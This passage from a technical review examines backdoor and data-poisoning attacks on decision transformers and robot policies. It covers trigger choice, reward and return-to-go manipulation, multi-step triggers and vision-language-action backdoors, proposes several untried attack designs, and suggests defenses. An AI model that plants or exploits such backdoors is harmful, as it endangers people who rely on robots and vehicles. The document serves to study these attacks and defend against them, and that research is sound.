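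Li and colleagues used Shapley values to choose triggers and then optimized them, reaching success rates of 98% on both Hopper and BipedalWalker against PPO, a standard online algorithm. Shapley values might also work for sequence policies, but they too measure influence on the output, which was a poor guide to choosing triggers in the Grad-CAM test.

A patient attacker may be able to find a good enough trigger by trial and error. Dai and colleagues needed three to eight hours to train a model, and the Hopper attack takes about a fifth as many steps. At that rate, testing all 680 sets of three state dimensions on HalfCheetah would take 17 to 45 days on one graphics card, and testing a few dozen would take a day or two.

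### Trigger values

A trigger's values matter as much as its position. Dai and colleagues compared five triggers in readings 8, 9 and 10, again with the rising action as the target. They kept each trigger fixed while training the weights.

| Trigger | HalfCheetah values | ASR | Walker2d values | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 0.479, 3.127, 4.433 | 0.000 | −4.111, 2.209, −0.837 | 0.617 |
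| BAFFLE's values | 4.561, −0.060, −0.114 | 0.000 | 2.022, −0.210, −0.374 | 0.000 |
| From the dataset | 1.953, −0.264, −1.665 | 0.000 | 1.536, −0.033, 2.571 | 0.000 |
| Optimized | −5.650, 6.800, −8.510 | 0.557 | −3.750, −9.800, −9.800 | 0.367 |
| Out of range | −100, 100, 100 | 0.000 | −100, 100, 100 | 0.000 |

BAFFLE's trigger values are typical speeds for a running robot, so the network has little to help it distinguish a triggered state from a clean one. The dataset trigger copies its values from a recorded state in which the robot's action was close to the target. This is sensible, but the recorded action also depended on the other 14 readings, which the trigger doesn't copy.

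The out-of-range trigger is harder to explain, because nothing in the clean data resembles it and the network should recognize it easily. The tanh layer might again be responsible. Its slope is 1 − y², where y is the output, and this falls to 0.002 when y is 0.999. If readings of 100 push the outputs to their limits, training has almost no gradient to pull them back to 0.1 or 0.2. The same trigger might then work well for a target action at those limits, but this test used only the rising action.

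On Walker2d, the handcrafted trigger scored 0.617 and the optimized one 0.367. This is weak evidence that a person can choose better values than the optimizer, because TrojanTO reached 0.569 in its test of trigger positions with a trigger optimized in the same three readings for the same target. The difference between the two optimized scores may be noise, or it may reflect the benefit of alternating between updating the trigger and the weights, which the handcrafted-trigger comparison left out. On HalfCheetah, only the optimized trigger worked.

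### Could a real sensor produce these readings?

The optimized trigger values correspond to some very unlikely movements. On Walker2d, the vertical velocity is −9.8 meters per second, which an object reaches after falling about 4.9 meters, but the walker's torso is normally a little over a meter from the ground. The rotational velocity is −9.8 radians per second, or about one and a half turns per second. On HalfCheetah, the trigger's upward velocity of 6.8 meters per second would carry the robot about 2.4 meters up.

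The sudden change would look even stranger, because Walker2d takes a reading every 0.008 seconds. Going from a normal vertical speed to −9.8 meters per second in one step implies an acceleration of more than 120 times gravity. A simple limit on the change between readings would catch this. Even the handcrafted Walker2d trigger has the robot moving backwards at 4.1 meters per second, when it normally moves forwards at about 2.

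Dai and colleagues list trigger values only for the speed readings. The main experiments used angles, so those triggers may have been milder. An attacker could also set tighter bounds on the optimizer, though this would probably lower the attack success rate.

A real trigger would also have to work despite measurement errors. To test this, they multiplied each trigger value by a random factor between 0.9 and 1.1 and measured the attack success rate (ASR).

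| Largest distortion | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.895 | 1.000 | 0.980 |
| 1% | 0.895 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
| 5% | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.870 | 1.000 | 0.777 |

The backdoor weakened gradually, but the target was all 1s, which probably makes the trigger look more robust than it would with other targets. If distortion lowers the input to a tanh from 3 to 2, the output falls only from 0.995 to 0.964, whereas lowering the input from 0 to −1 moves the output from 0 to −0.76. The test also distorted only the trigger, while a real robot's other sensors would be noisy too. Dai and colleagues point out that when a trigger tolerates distortion, readings merely similar to it may also activate the backdoor, which makes the backdoor easier to discover.

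On a physical robot, an attacker may control only what the camera sees. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this case on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot that navigates with a camera and a laser distance sensor. The attacker could put a printed patch on the floor but couldn't alter the laser readings. Three earlier attacks made a PPO policy carry out the target behavior in only 21% to 57% of trials.

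One attack on a robot policy used an image generator to produce many versions of the trigger patch during training, so the policy learned to respond to a range of appearances. The attack succeeded in 83.5% of trials, compared with 43.4% for a single fixed patch, while the robot's success rate on its normal task fell only from 91.1% to 89.1%. Like TrojanTO, it trained the policy directly towards the target behavior on triggered inputs, so a similar approach might work on a sequence policy that uses camera images. However, the targets were broad behaviors such as turning left or stopping, which are easier to achieve than an exact setting for every motor.

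Attackers can sometimes change a state reading without touching the sensor. The driving attack in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* uses other cars to do this, and a well-timed push might work on a walking robot. But a push changes many readings at once, and only in physically possible ways, so the attacker would have to train the backdoor on recordings of real pushes instead of choosing three numbers freely.

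## Rewards and return-to-go as a route for the attacker

A decision transformer's input contains no rewards, so an attacker who alters a reward can affect the policy only through the returns-to-go (RTGs). Each RTG includes every later reward, so one false reward changes the RTGs for all the actions before it. Dai and colleagues changed rewards while planting backdoors in trained models and found that this made almost no difference. That result probably doesn't extend to poisoned training data, where the RTGs help determine which recorded actions the policy copies when a user asks for a high return. An attacker might also use an unusual RTG as the trigger, which would require no access to a robot's sensors.

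### How one reward changes many labels

Suppose a recording has five steps, each with a reward of 1, and the attacker raises the third reward to 4. In the last two columns, the attacker also lowers the second reward by 3.

| Step | Original reward | RTG | Third reward raised | RTG | Raised and offset | RTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 7 | −2 | 4 |
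| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the third reward by 3 adds 3 to the RTGs of steps 1, 2 and 3 and doesn't change the later ones. In general, adding Δ to the reward at step k adds Δ to R(t) for every t ≤ k. The attacker hasn't changed the actions at steps 1 and 2, but they now look like the start of an episode that earned 8.

When the network predicts the poisoned action at step 3, its input doesn't yet show the false reward itself. The RTGs are 8, 7 and 6, falling by 1 each time as in the clean recording, and the drop from 6 to 2 appears only at step 4. Until then, the window looks like a clean one with a constant added to every RTG, a shift that *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* defines formally.

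In a long recording, this side effect could expose the attacker. Raising the reward at step 500 by 1,000 adds 1,000 to the RTGs of 500 steps, and perhaps only one of them contains the target action. The other 499 may contain mediocre actions, and a policy that copies them at high targets could perform worse without the trigger. Lowering the previous reward by the same amount avoids this. In the last column, only step 3 gets a higher RTG, and the recording's total return stays at 5. But a negative reward might look odd, and the RTG now rises from 4 to 6 just before the poisoned action, a rise that is unlikely at deployment.

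### Tying the target action to high returns

Users normally ask for a high return, such as 3,600 on Hopper. If the target action appears only in recordings with RTGs around 1,000, the network might learn to produce it only at that level. Raising the rewards later in those recordings would bring the RTGs of the poisoned steps into the range that users request.

How much the attacker gains by choosing the RTGs of poisoned steps depends on the trigger. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, every triggered example has the target action whatever its RTG, so the simplest rule for the network is to ignore the RTG, and rewards matter little. Rewards could matter much more if the trigger looks like an ordinary reading. Suppose the network can tell 1,000 poisoned steps from 100,000 clean ones only by their RTGs. If both kinds have the same range of RTGs, about 1% of the steps at any RTG are poisoned.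 With a clean action of −0.5 and a target action of 1, the best prediction is −0.485. Now suppose only 2,000 of the clean steps have RTGs near the user's target return, and the attacker moves all 1,000 poisoned steps there. A third of the steps near that return are then poisoned, and the best prediction is 0.

In principle, an attacker who can edit only rewards could still plant a backdoor. For example, 90% of the recordings of an unusual pose might have a torque of 0.6 and 10% a torque of −1. If both groups have similar RTGs, the policy outputs the average, 0.44. The attacker then raises later rewards in the −1 recordings until their RTGs are higher than all the others. When a user asks for a return that high, the only matching examples have a torque of −1, so the pose works as a trigger even though the attacker has changed no states or actions. The attack requires the harmful action to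 be in the data already, and nobody seems to have tried it on a decision transformer.

The attacker would need to make large changes to the rewards. A value-based learner may switch actions over a difference of 2 points, but raising one Hopper reward from 3 to 4 changes an RTG of 3,000 by only 0.03%. Inflating rewards at random steps, as *BAFFLE* does, also raises the RTGs of both clean and poisoned steps, so it does little to link the target action to high returns.

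In their own BAFFLE-style experiments, Dai and colleagues set every reward in a poisoned trajectory to 4, which may not have raised the rewards. A clean decision transformer earns about 5 per step on HalfCheetah, so a reward of 4 probably tied the target action to below-average returns. That fits the attack's poor results on HalfCheetah, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the attack seems to have done even worse on Walker2d, where 4 is probably a little above normal. They tested no other reward value.

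### TrojanTO's reward test

In a separate test of their post-training attack, Dai and colleagues set the rewards paired with the target action to several preset values, planted the backdoor, and tracked the attack success rate (ASR) and normal performance (BTP) during training. On Walker2d and Hopper, both scores changed in much the same way whatever the reward. They concluded that manipulating rewards is ineffective against sequence policies, and TrojanTO leaves the RTGs unchanged.

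This is good evidence that their attacker doesn't need rewards. That attacker can keep training until the policy behaves as intended, and the model has already learned from clean data how to respond to RTGs. Someone who poisons a dataset has neither advantage.

The test also used a target of all 1s, one of the two easiest. That target succeeds almost every time, so a better reward could hardly help. The similar curves suggest that rewards didn't speed up the attack either, but a harder target, such as the rising action, would have been more informative. Both tasks also give a reward at nearly every step. In AntMaze, where the only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, a single false reward could double the RTG of a successful recording.

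Dai and colleagues also don't explain how the new rewards entered the RTGs, so it is unclear what the network received. If they changed the rewards but kept RTGs calculated from the original recordings, the input would have been identical in every version and the result would be trivial. If they recalculated the RTGs, adding 1 to each reward in a 20-step window would still have changed an RTG of 3,000 by less than 1%. The attack also differed slightly from the final one in that it put the trigger in every state of the window and updated the trigger and the weights together in every epoch.

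The claim that rewards don't matter is therefore plausible for an attacker who edits a trained model, and probably also for one who poisons actions and uses a very distinctive trigger. It is doubtful for data poisoning in general. Researchers could test it by training decision transformers from scratch on three copies of a poisoned dataset, with the rewards of the poisoned trajectories raised in one copy, lowered in another and unchanged in the third. They would then measure ASR at several target returns, with both an ordinary-looking trigger and a distinctive one.

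### What wrong return labels do before training

Offline learners can work well even when the rewards are wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the rewards in dozens of datasets with zeros, random numbers or the negative of the true reward. Several learners, including CQL, IQL and the decision transformer, often still produced good policies. Li and colleagues attribute this to the learners' caution, which keeps them close to recorded behavior, and to a bias in many datasets, where the longest recordings are also the best.

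The RTG itself may pass that bias on to a decision transformer. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a 1,000-step episode has a first RTG of about 500, while one that ends in a fall after 200 steps has about 100. A high target therefore still favors behavior from the recordings in which the robot stayed upright. If every reward is zero, every RTG is also zero, and the model is doing behavior cloning with a history as input.

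These results suggest that crude reward corruption may do little damage on the standard benchmarks. CQL and IQL also withstood it, so the results don't show that sequence policies are unusually robust. Attacks on other learners don't always require altering rewards either. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on reinforcement-learning agents in which the attacker can't alter rewards. Li and colleagues applied the same rule to the whole dataset, whereas a backdoor attacker would choose which actions get the false rewards.

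Games against an opponent provide clearer evidence that return labels can mislead a decision transformer. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with two moves. Either move can earn 6 if the opponent replies badly, but against the best reply one earns 0 and the other 1. The training data come from random play, so a return of 6 appears after both moves. A decision transformer conditioned on a return of 6 treats both as good and fails to choose the safer one.

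Setting a realistic target return doesn't always solve the problem. Tang and colleagues tested a decision transformer on a gambling game with three actions, whose worst-case returns were −15, −6 and 1. Even with a target of 1, it averaged less than 1, because the action that could lose 6 also sometimes earned 1 in the data. As the target approached 5, it increasingly chose the action that could lose 15.

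Their solution leaves the recorded states and actions alone and changes only the RTGs. It estimates what each action would earn if the opponent always made the best reply found in the data, and trains an ordinary decision transformer on those estimates. On Connect Four, where a win scores 1 and a loss −1, the two versions had these average scores:

| How often the opponent plays optimally | Original RTGs | Worst-case RTGs |
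|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| 50% | −0.28 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1 | −1 |

In robot tasks where an adversary applied part of the force, the gains were less consistent. The worst-case return rose from 112 to 478 on one Hopper dataset but fell from 430 to 406 on one Walker2d dataset. In Connect Four, however, changing the return labels before training was enough to change how well the policy played, which is good evidence that rewards matter to a sequence policy.

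Luck can mislead the policy in the same way as a weak opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) describes a game in which two moves always give a reward of 8. Against an opponent that plays well, a third move gives 15 with a probability of 10% and 5 otherwise, for an average of 6. A policy conditioned on a very high return tends to copy the rare recordings where the third move gave 15. Worst-case returns-to-go don't solve this, because they don't account for how unlikely the good outcome was.

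None of these policies has a backdoor, and the labels record real outcomes. But an attacker could exploit the same weakness by contributing Connect Four games in which the opponent deliberately loses whenever the first player makes a certain bad move. A data check would find no false rewards, and the decision transformer would learn to associate that move with winning. A value-based learner that didn't model the opponent could make the same mistake, so sequence policies aren't necessarily easier targets for this attack.

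### The return-to-go as a trigger

An RTG trigger would be specific to return-conditioned policies, because behavior cloning and ordinary value-based learners have no such input. Searches of arXiv for "return-to-go token", "target return", "reward-conditioned" and "goal-conditioned" found no published attack of this kind. *BehaviorGuard*'s (2026) classification of triggers for reinforcement-learning agents covers image patches, particular states and sequences of actions, but not returns. The search for "target return" did find *RAT* (2024), which makes a decision transformer perform chosen behaviors by altering its observations, without planting a backdoor. The rest of this discussion of RTG triggers is therefore based on analysis rather than experiments.

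A target return used as a trigger is probably most similar to a trigger phrase in an instruction to a language model. In *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025), the attacker puts a rare phrase in the user's request to a language agent, and further triggers then come from the agent's environment. A target return is also an instruction, but it is a single number, and the software changes it after every reward.

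An attacker could plant such a backdoor after training by using TrojanTO's two losses and adding a constant to the RTG in the copied window instead of a trigger to the state. Poisoning the data would be less direct, since the attacker would have to change rewards until the recorded RTGs reached the trigger value. In either case, the trigger value should be rare in clean data. Hopper recordings contain RTGs from near zero to about 3,600, so 10,000 would be a much better trigger than 2,000. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that training doesn't constrain what a policy does at returns far above those in the data. An attacker could therefore add a response there without disturbing normal behavior.

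Several people could set the value at deployment:

- The user chooses the initial target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that choosing it is difficult, since a low target can produce mediocre behavior and a high one can take the model outside its data. Many users would probably copy the value in the publisher's instructions, and the publisher may be the attacker.
- Someone with access to the control software could change the stored RTG. But that person could probably change the robot's actions too, so the backdoor would add little except disguise.
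- Someone who can falsify rewards could move the RTG indirectly. If the RTG is 2,100 and the software receives a false reward of −5,000, the next RTG is 7,100.

The user might also activate the trigger by accident. Some users set the target above the theoretical maximum, as *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* describes, and this could set off a trigger at 10,000 during routine testing. A trigger at a negative RTG would be less likely to go off in testing. If every reward in the clean data is positive, a negative RTG never appears there, but it can appear at deployment when the robot earns more than the user requested. For example, if the user asks for 1,000 and the robot earns 3 per step, the RTG turns negative after 334 steps, so a shorter test would miss the backdoor. This is plausible because *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that decision transformers often fail to match the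 requested return.

### How long an RTG trigger lasts

An exact return-to-go (RTG) value stops working as a trigger once the robot receives a reward, because the reward is subtracted from the RTG. If the user enters 5,000 and the first reward is 3, the next RTG is 4,997. A trigger that covers a range of values lasts longer. For example, if the backdoor responds to any RTG above 4,500, a robot that starts at 5,000 and receives 3 per step stays above the threshold for about 167 steps. In AntMaze, the robot receives no reward until it reaches the goal, so even an exact value would last until then.

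A pattern in the RTGs' decimals could also last throughout the episode. All rewards in the toy recording are whole numbers, so its clean RTGs are too. If a user asks for 10.5, the RTGs are 10.5, 9.5, 9.5, 7.5 and 6.5, which all end in .5. Real robot rewards usually have decimals of their own, which would destroy the pattern.

The old RTG also stays in the context window after subtraction produces a new one. With a window of 20 timesteps, the policy's input includes the first RTG for actions 1 to 20 but not for action 21. The effect of a later attack can depend on which value the attacker changes. The next table shows the toy robot with a target of 10 when the attacker adds 100 at step 3.

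| What the attacker changes | RTGs at steps 1 to 5 | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 9, 9, 7, 6 | None |
| The value the software stores | 10, 9, 109, 107, 106 | The rest of the episode |
| Only the copy sent to the policy | 10, 9, 109, 7, 6 | Current for one step, visible for 20 |

Changing the stored value shifts every later RTG, because the software keeps subtracting from the altered number, whereas changing only the copy creates a single spike. The spike implies a reward of −100 followed by one of 102, a pattern that clean data would rarely contain. The attacker could therefore train the policy to respond while the spike remains in the window.

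Wang and colleagues proposed removing old returns-to-go (RTGs) from the decision transformer, arguing that they reveal only past rewards, which the policy doesn't need once it has the history of states and actions. An attacker might therefore be able to train a response to old RTGs without interfering with the policy's normal behavior. Their redesigned model takes only the latest RTG and applies it after the transformer has processed the states and actions, so a spike in the RTG could directly affect only one action. Blocking the old RTGs in an ordinary decision transformer also slightly improved its performance, so this defense might not sacrifice performance.

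Limiting the RTG to the range found in the training data would block triggers such as 10,000 or −50. It would also prevent legitimate requests for higher returns, which Chen and colleagues found could improve results on the Atari game Seaquest. That loss seems minor for most robot tasks. The limit wouldn't stop a trigger that combines an ordinary RTG with an unusual time, such as an RTG of 3,000 near the end of an episode.

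### False rewards at deployment

An attacker can also use rewards to steer some transformers at deployment without a backdoor. Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, studied a Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns a new task from the states, actions and rewards in its context without changing its weights. The attacker falsified the reward in 40% of steps.

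In one test, the policy had 500 tries to find and use the best of five options with different average rewards. The attack raised its regret, the expected reward it lost by not always choosing the best option, from 11.5 to 59.4. In a grid with two goals, the policy's true reward fell from 306.8 to 143.5.

Other learners were vulnerable too. The regret of Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing between uncertain options, rose from 8.7 to 94.3 under an attack designed for it. Q-learning, a value-based method, lost almost no performance in the grid when the attack targeted it, but Sasnauskas and colleagues trained that attacker for 5 rounds, compared with 300 for the attacker that targeted the transformer. The experiments therefore don't show that transformers are generally more sensitive to false rewards.

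The results apply only loosely to decision transformers. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer needs past rewards to identify its task, while a decision transformer has already learned its task and uses rewards only to update the RTG. But errors in that update accumulate. If an attacker adds 1 to the reported reward in 40% of steps, the RTG is 400 too low after 1,000 steps. Since a decision transformer's behavior tends to follow its RTG, reporting too much reward could make the robot perform worse, as if the user had asked for a lower return.

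## Triggers and effects that extend over several timesteps

Most of the tests so far put a trigger in one state and measured one action, but an attacker may want to control a robot for longer. One false height reading could make the toy robot apply full torque for the next ten steps. The attacker could instead repeat the false reading and force one action each time. The trigger could also be a sequence of readings that each look ordinary, such as a height that rises, falls and rises again.

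A lasting effect usually requires the policy to remember a trigger that has disappeared. Repeating the trigger requires no memory, but the attacker needs more access to the sensors. A sequence trigger only works if the policy can compare observations from different times, which a decision transformer can do and most value-based learners can't. Dai and colleagues demonstrated lasting effects and repeated triggers on sequence policies. The only evidence for sequence triggers on a decision transformer comes from a driving study, where the attack harmed it less than it harmed value-based learners.

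### One trigger, many actions

Dai and colleagues planted what they call a persistent backdoor. The trigger appears in one state, and the policy should then keep producing the target action for k more steps. The table gives the combined score (CP).

| Steps the effect should last (k) | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.922 | 0.972 | 0.993 |
| 5 | 0.898 | 0.965 | 0.876 |
| 10 | 0.847 | 0.954 | 0.928 |
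| 15 | 0.880 | 0.948 | 0.973 |

For effects lasting 5 to 15 steps, the CP was between 0.847 and 0.973, so making the effect last weakened the attack only slightly. But the target was all 1s, which is one of the two easiest targets. The usual attack success rate checks one action, and Dai and colleagues don't say whether all the later actions also had to match the target for an attack to count as a success. Requiring them all to match would be a much harder test. If each of 15 actions independently matched 99% of the time, all 15 would match in only 86% of episodes.

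A decision transformer (DT) has no memory beyond its context window, so the window's length limits how long a trigger can directly affect its actions. If the window holds 20 timesteps and the trigger appears only at step 100, the policy receives the trigger as input from step 100 through step 119, and the trigger can directly affect those 20 actions.

Dai and colleagues conclude that the backdoor deactivates once the trigger leaves the context window. An attacker might get around this limit, though nobody seems to have tried. The window also contains the policy's own past actions, and after 20 steps of full torque they are all 1s. An attacker could train the policy to output another 1 after a run of 1s, so that each forced action helps to cause the next. The effect could then continue long after the trigger has left the window. It might also start by accident if normal control ever produces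 a similar run, so an unusual sequence of actions would probably work better than all 1s.

The Decision ConvFormer (DC) would be a good model to test for such a chain. In its original design, each filter spans six tokens, so three layers reach back only 15 tokens, or five timesteps. If a three-layer DC can sustain a 15-step effect, its recent actions, or the unusual states they lead to, must be carrying the signal. The reported persistence results don't include the architecture used.

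The short memory may also help a defender. Software that detects a suspicious reading could delete the whole window and restart the policy from the current state. This would remove both the trigger and the forced actions, but the policy would have to act for a few steps with little history.

### Repeating the trigger

Dai and colleagues also presented the trigger several times in an episode and measured the return as a share of the clean policy's return. The last column shows how each result compares with the backdoored policy's return without the trigger.

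| When the trigger appears | Return (clean policy = 1) | Return lost |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.866 | – |
| Every 50 steps | 0.398 | 54% |
| Every 20 steps | 0.273 | 68% |
| Every 10 steps | 0.162 | 81% |
| For 5 steps in a row | 0.766 | 12% |
| For 10 steps in a row | 0.018 | 98% |
| For 20 steps in a row | 0.018 | 98% |

With a trigger every 10 steps, TrojanTO did far more damage than BAFFLE, which cost its victim 36% of its return.

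Consecutive triggers can be much more harmful than scattered ones. In a 1,000-step episode, a trigger every 50 steps appears about 20 times and reduces the return by 54%, while 20 triggers in a row reduce it by 98%. When the triggers are scattered, the robot has 49 steps between them to regain its balance. The big difference between 5 and 10 triggers in a row probably has a similar explanation, since a robot can recover from a short stumble but not once it has tipped too far.

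The 0.018 figure also suggests that the triggers began very early. A clean DT earns 3,081 on Hopper, so 1.8% of that is about 55 points, which an unattacked robot collects in about 20 steps. If the triggers had started halfway through the episode, the robot would already have earned about half its normal return. An early fall would also explain why 20 triggers did no more damage than 10, since the episode would already have been over. This is a guess, because Dai and colleagues don't give the tasks or the starting step for these results.

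TrojanTO also doesn't report how the same triggers affect a clean policy. Ten false readings in a row might make any walking robot fall, in which case the backdoor would add little. Nor does the paper report how often the policy produced the target action under these schedules. The attack alters one state per training batch, so the policy never trained on a window with ten triggers in a row. The policy may have produced the target action ten times, or it may have stopped working properly.

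Dai and colleagues argue that repeated triggers would let an attacker carry out a longer plan. In their example, a self-driving car misses its exit, turns into a side street and stops somewhere secluded. Their experiment shows only that repeating a trigger can ruin a policy's return. Steering a car to a chosen place would also take several different target actions at the right moments.

### Triggers made of several observations

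Researchers first built triggers of this kind for recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the past from step to step. In *A Temporal-Pattern Backdoor Attack to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2022) attacked a policy that assigns incoming jobs to ten virtual machines in a cloud data center. The policy was a Q-network (a value-based learner) with an LSTM, a type of recurrent memory. An attacker could deliver the trigger by sending ordinary-looking jobs in a certain order, without touching the system's sensors.

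They define a trigger in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about events in time. The basic statement compares two observations:

f(dᵢ, dⱼ) ~ c

Here f is an arithmetic operation such as subtraction, ~ is a comparison such as "less than", and c is a constant. The attacker combines these statements using "and", "or" and "if, then, otherwise". In one of their examples, the readings 0.42, 0.47, 0.05 and 0.17 contain a trigger because they meet these conditions:

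- d₁ − d₂ is below 0.01. Here it is −0.05.
- d₂ − d₃ is above 0.4. Here it is 0.42.
- If d₃ − d₄ is below −0.1, then d₄ − d₂ must be above −0.35. Otherwise, d₄ − d₁ must be below 0.1. Here d₃ − d₄ is −0.12, so the first rule applies, and d₄ − d₂ is −0.30.

None of the four readings has to be unusual, so a filter that checks them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

The attacker controls the training and, whenever a trigger pattern finishes, replaces each reward r (between 0 and 1) with 1 − r for the next few steps, so the network learns that bad assignments earn high rewards during those steps. Yu and colleagues tested patterns of four to six observations with effects lasting three to seven steps. On average, performance got worse after 97.5% of triggers, and the policy kept 97.8% of its normal performance when no trigger appeared. Yu and colleagues mostly kept patterns and effects to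 ten steps or fewer because an LSTM has trouble remembering for longer.

In an earlier attack, the victim learns more like a DT does. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) trained an LSTM policy by behavior cloning on recorded two-player games. In some recordings, the opponent briefly stood still and the player then started trying to lose. The trained policy copied both the normal play and the switch to losing. When the opponent used the trigger, the policy's winning rate fell by 17 to 37 percentage points, depending on the game. Longer triggers were more effective in a race between four-legged robots, where the victim won about 50% of races without a trigger, 41% after a 5-step trigger and 5% after a 100-step one.

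Memory of the trigger faded here too, so Wang and colleagues trained the losing player to lose quickly by penalizing every extra step. In a race between humanoid robots, it lost in 54 steps on average, compared with 110 for a player that did nothing. In the four-legged race, it still took 223 steps to lose. The trigger would leave a DT's 20-step window long before then, and after that only the DT's own bad moves could keep the behavior going.

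Short patterns should work well as triggers for a DT, because it receives the last 20 states exactly and can use attention to compare any two of them, while an LSTM has to keep old observations in a compressed summary. The *BACKDOORL* results also show that imitation alone can teach a policy to change its behavior because of something it saw earlier. To poison a DT this way, an attacker would replace the actions that follow each pattern and wouldn't need to reverse any rewards. Someone editing a trained model could extend TrojanTO's trigger from one state to several and optimize them together. Neither attack appears in the published work on decision transformers.

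### Other cars as the trigger

*Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* applies temporal logic to driving. The attacker drives two cars near the victim, and their movements are the trigger. In the simplest version, both cars pass the victim at the same time, one on each side. The victim then suddenly turns left or brakes.

The attacker describes the maneuver as a set of places and times, for example "car A reaches this square between seconds 2 and 4, and car B reaches that one". A program simulates the cars and scores each attempt, changing their speeds and starting positions until the score is positive, which means the cars did what the description requires. The attacker then adds recordings of these maneuvers to the training data, with the victim's action changed to the target action.

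Poisoned recordings made up 10% of the data. The attacker also added an equal number of near misses, such as only one car passing, in which the victim drives normally. Adding these reduced the victim's failure rate in traffic that merely resembled the two-car pass from 100% to between 0% and 11%. An attacker using a sequence trigger on a DT would probably need near misses as well, since the network could otherwise learn to react to only part of the sequence.

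Most of the learners, though, couldn't detect this trigger as a sequence, because behavior cloning (BC) and standard value-based learners choose an action from the current state alone. In this simulator the state is mostly a list of laser distances to nearby objects, so these learners can react only to a snapshot of two cars side by side, however the cars got there. This may explain why one experiment failed. The attackers wanted the backdoor to respond only to cars passing at 60 miles per hour, but it responded at anything from 25 to 80, even after they added near misses at other speeds. Detecting another car's speed takes at least two laser scans, so a policy with a window of recent states might learn the distinction.

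The study covered BC, BCQ, CoptiDICE and two methods designed for safety, BC-safe and the constrained decision transformer (CDT). Of the five, only CDT had a context window. It is a DT that takes a limit on safety costs as well as a target return. BC-safe is behavior cloning on only the safer recordings. CoptiDICE isn't a standard value-based learner like CQL, but it also uses estimates of long-run reward to decide which recorded actions to favor.

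The table shows how much return each poisoned policy lost when the trigger appeared, as calculated from the published returns. The last column shows the share of trips on which the car failed to reach its destination, averaged over the three tasks.

| Learner | Easy | Medium | Hard | Failed trips, without → with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 48% | 81% | 12% | 38% → 64% |
| BC-safe | 48% | 81% | 74% | 40% → 79% |
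| BCQ | 66% | 84% | 64% | 22% → 77% |
| CoptiDICE | 98% | 86% | 81% | 16% → 100% |
| CDT | 51% | 35% | 36% | 27% → 69% |

The CDT lost less return than BCQ and CoptiDICE on every task. This is the most direct evidence so far that a sequence policy can be harder to poison than a learner that estimates values, but it is weak. The published results don't include the variation across training runs, and BC's losses ranged from 12% to 81%, so chance could matter a lot. The paper's results for one passing car on the medium and hard tasks are also identical in every column to those for two cars, so the paper has at least one copying error. The scores show only that the car failed, not whether it made the sudden turn the attacker wanted.

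The attack's developers suspect that the CDT did better because it chooses actions partly at random, and so sometimes avoids the target action. Having it always take its most likely action would test this.

Another possible explanation is that a CDT could learn to associate the sudden turn with low returns, because the poisoned recordings were short and had low total rewards. It would then avoid the turn when the user sets a high return-to-go. If so, setting a lower return-to-go should make the trigger work better, and so should raising the rewards in the poisoned recordings.

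The trigger could also occur by chance. In a sample of recorded American traffic, the two-car pass made up 0.13% of all passing events. A car would rarely encounter it on a single trip, but a fleet would encounter it regularly.

### Robots that follow instructions

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the drawer", and output robot movements. They mostly learn by imitating demonstrations and have no return-to-go, so they are closer to behavior cloning than to a DT. Researchers have recently used them to study backdoors that control a whole task.

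*State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the starting position of a robot arm as the trigger. A technician who calibrates the arm could set it without adding anything to the scene. The attack poisoned 10% of the demonstrations by changing the starting position and reversing the sign of every action. On a real arm, the trigger made five models fail between 89.5% and 98.3% of the time, depending on the model and task, while success without the trigger usually fell by only a few percentage points.

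Here a trigger at the start ruins the entire task, but the model may not need memory for this. Guo and colleagues describe the model's input as the starting position in one passage and the current position in another. If the model keeps receiving the starting position, the trigger stays in its input. If it receives the current position, the first wrong moves take the arm to places that appear mostly in poisoned demonstrations, where the model again copies the reversed actions. Some of these models also output a long series of actions from a single observation, so one trigger can affect the whole series. A DT outputs one action at a time, so a trigger couldn't affect it that way, but wrong moves could also lead it into unfamiliar states.

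On a set of long simulated tasks in *State Backdoor*, one backdoored model failed 52% of its attempts without the trigger and 46% with it. Its published attack success rate of 46% therefore seems to reflect ordinary failures rather than an effect of the trigger.

A starting-position trigger might work particularly well on a DT, because at the first step the window contains only the target return and the first state, with no history to outweigh the trigger. In the middle of an episode, a triggered state shares the window with up to 19 steps of normal history. Dai and colleagues don't report how TrojanTO's success varies with the step at which the trigger appears.

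In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to make a robot ignore its instruction when a certain object is in view, and instead pick up that object and put it on a plate. This is harder than making the robot fail. They poisoned only 1% of the demonstrations. Across four models and four sets of simulated tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in an average of 78.2% of triggered episodes, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier attack.

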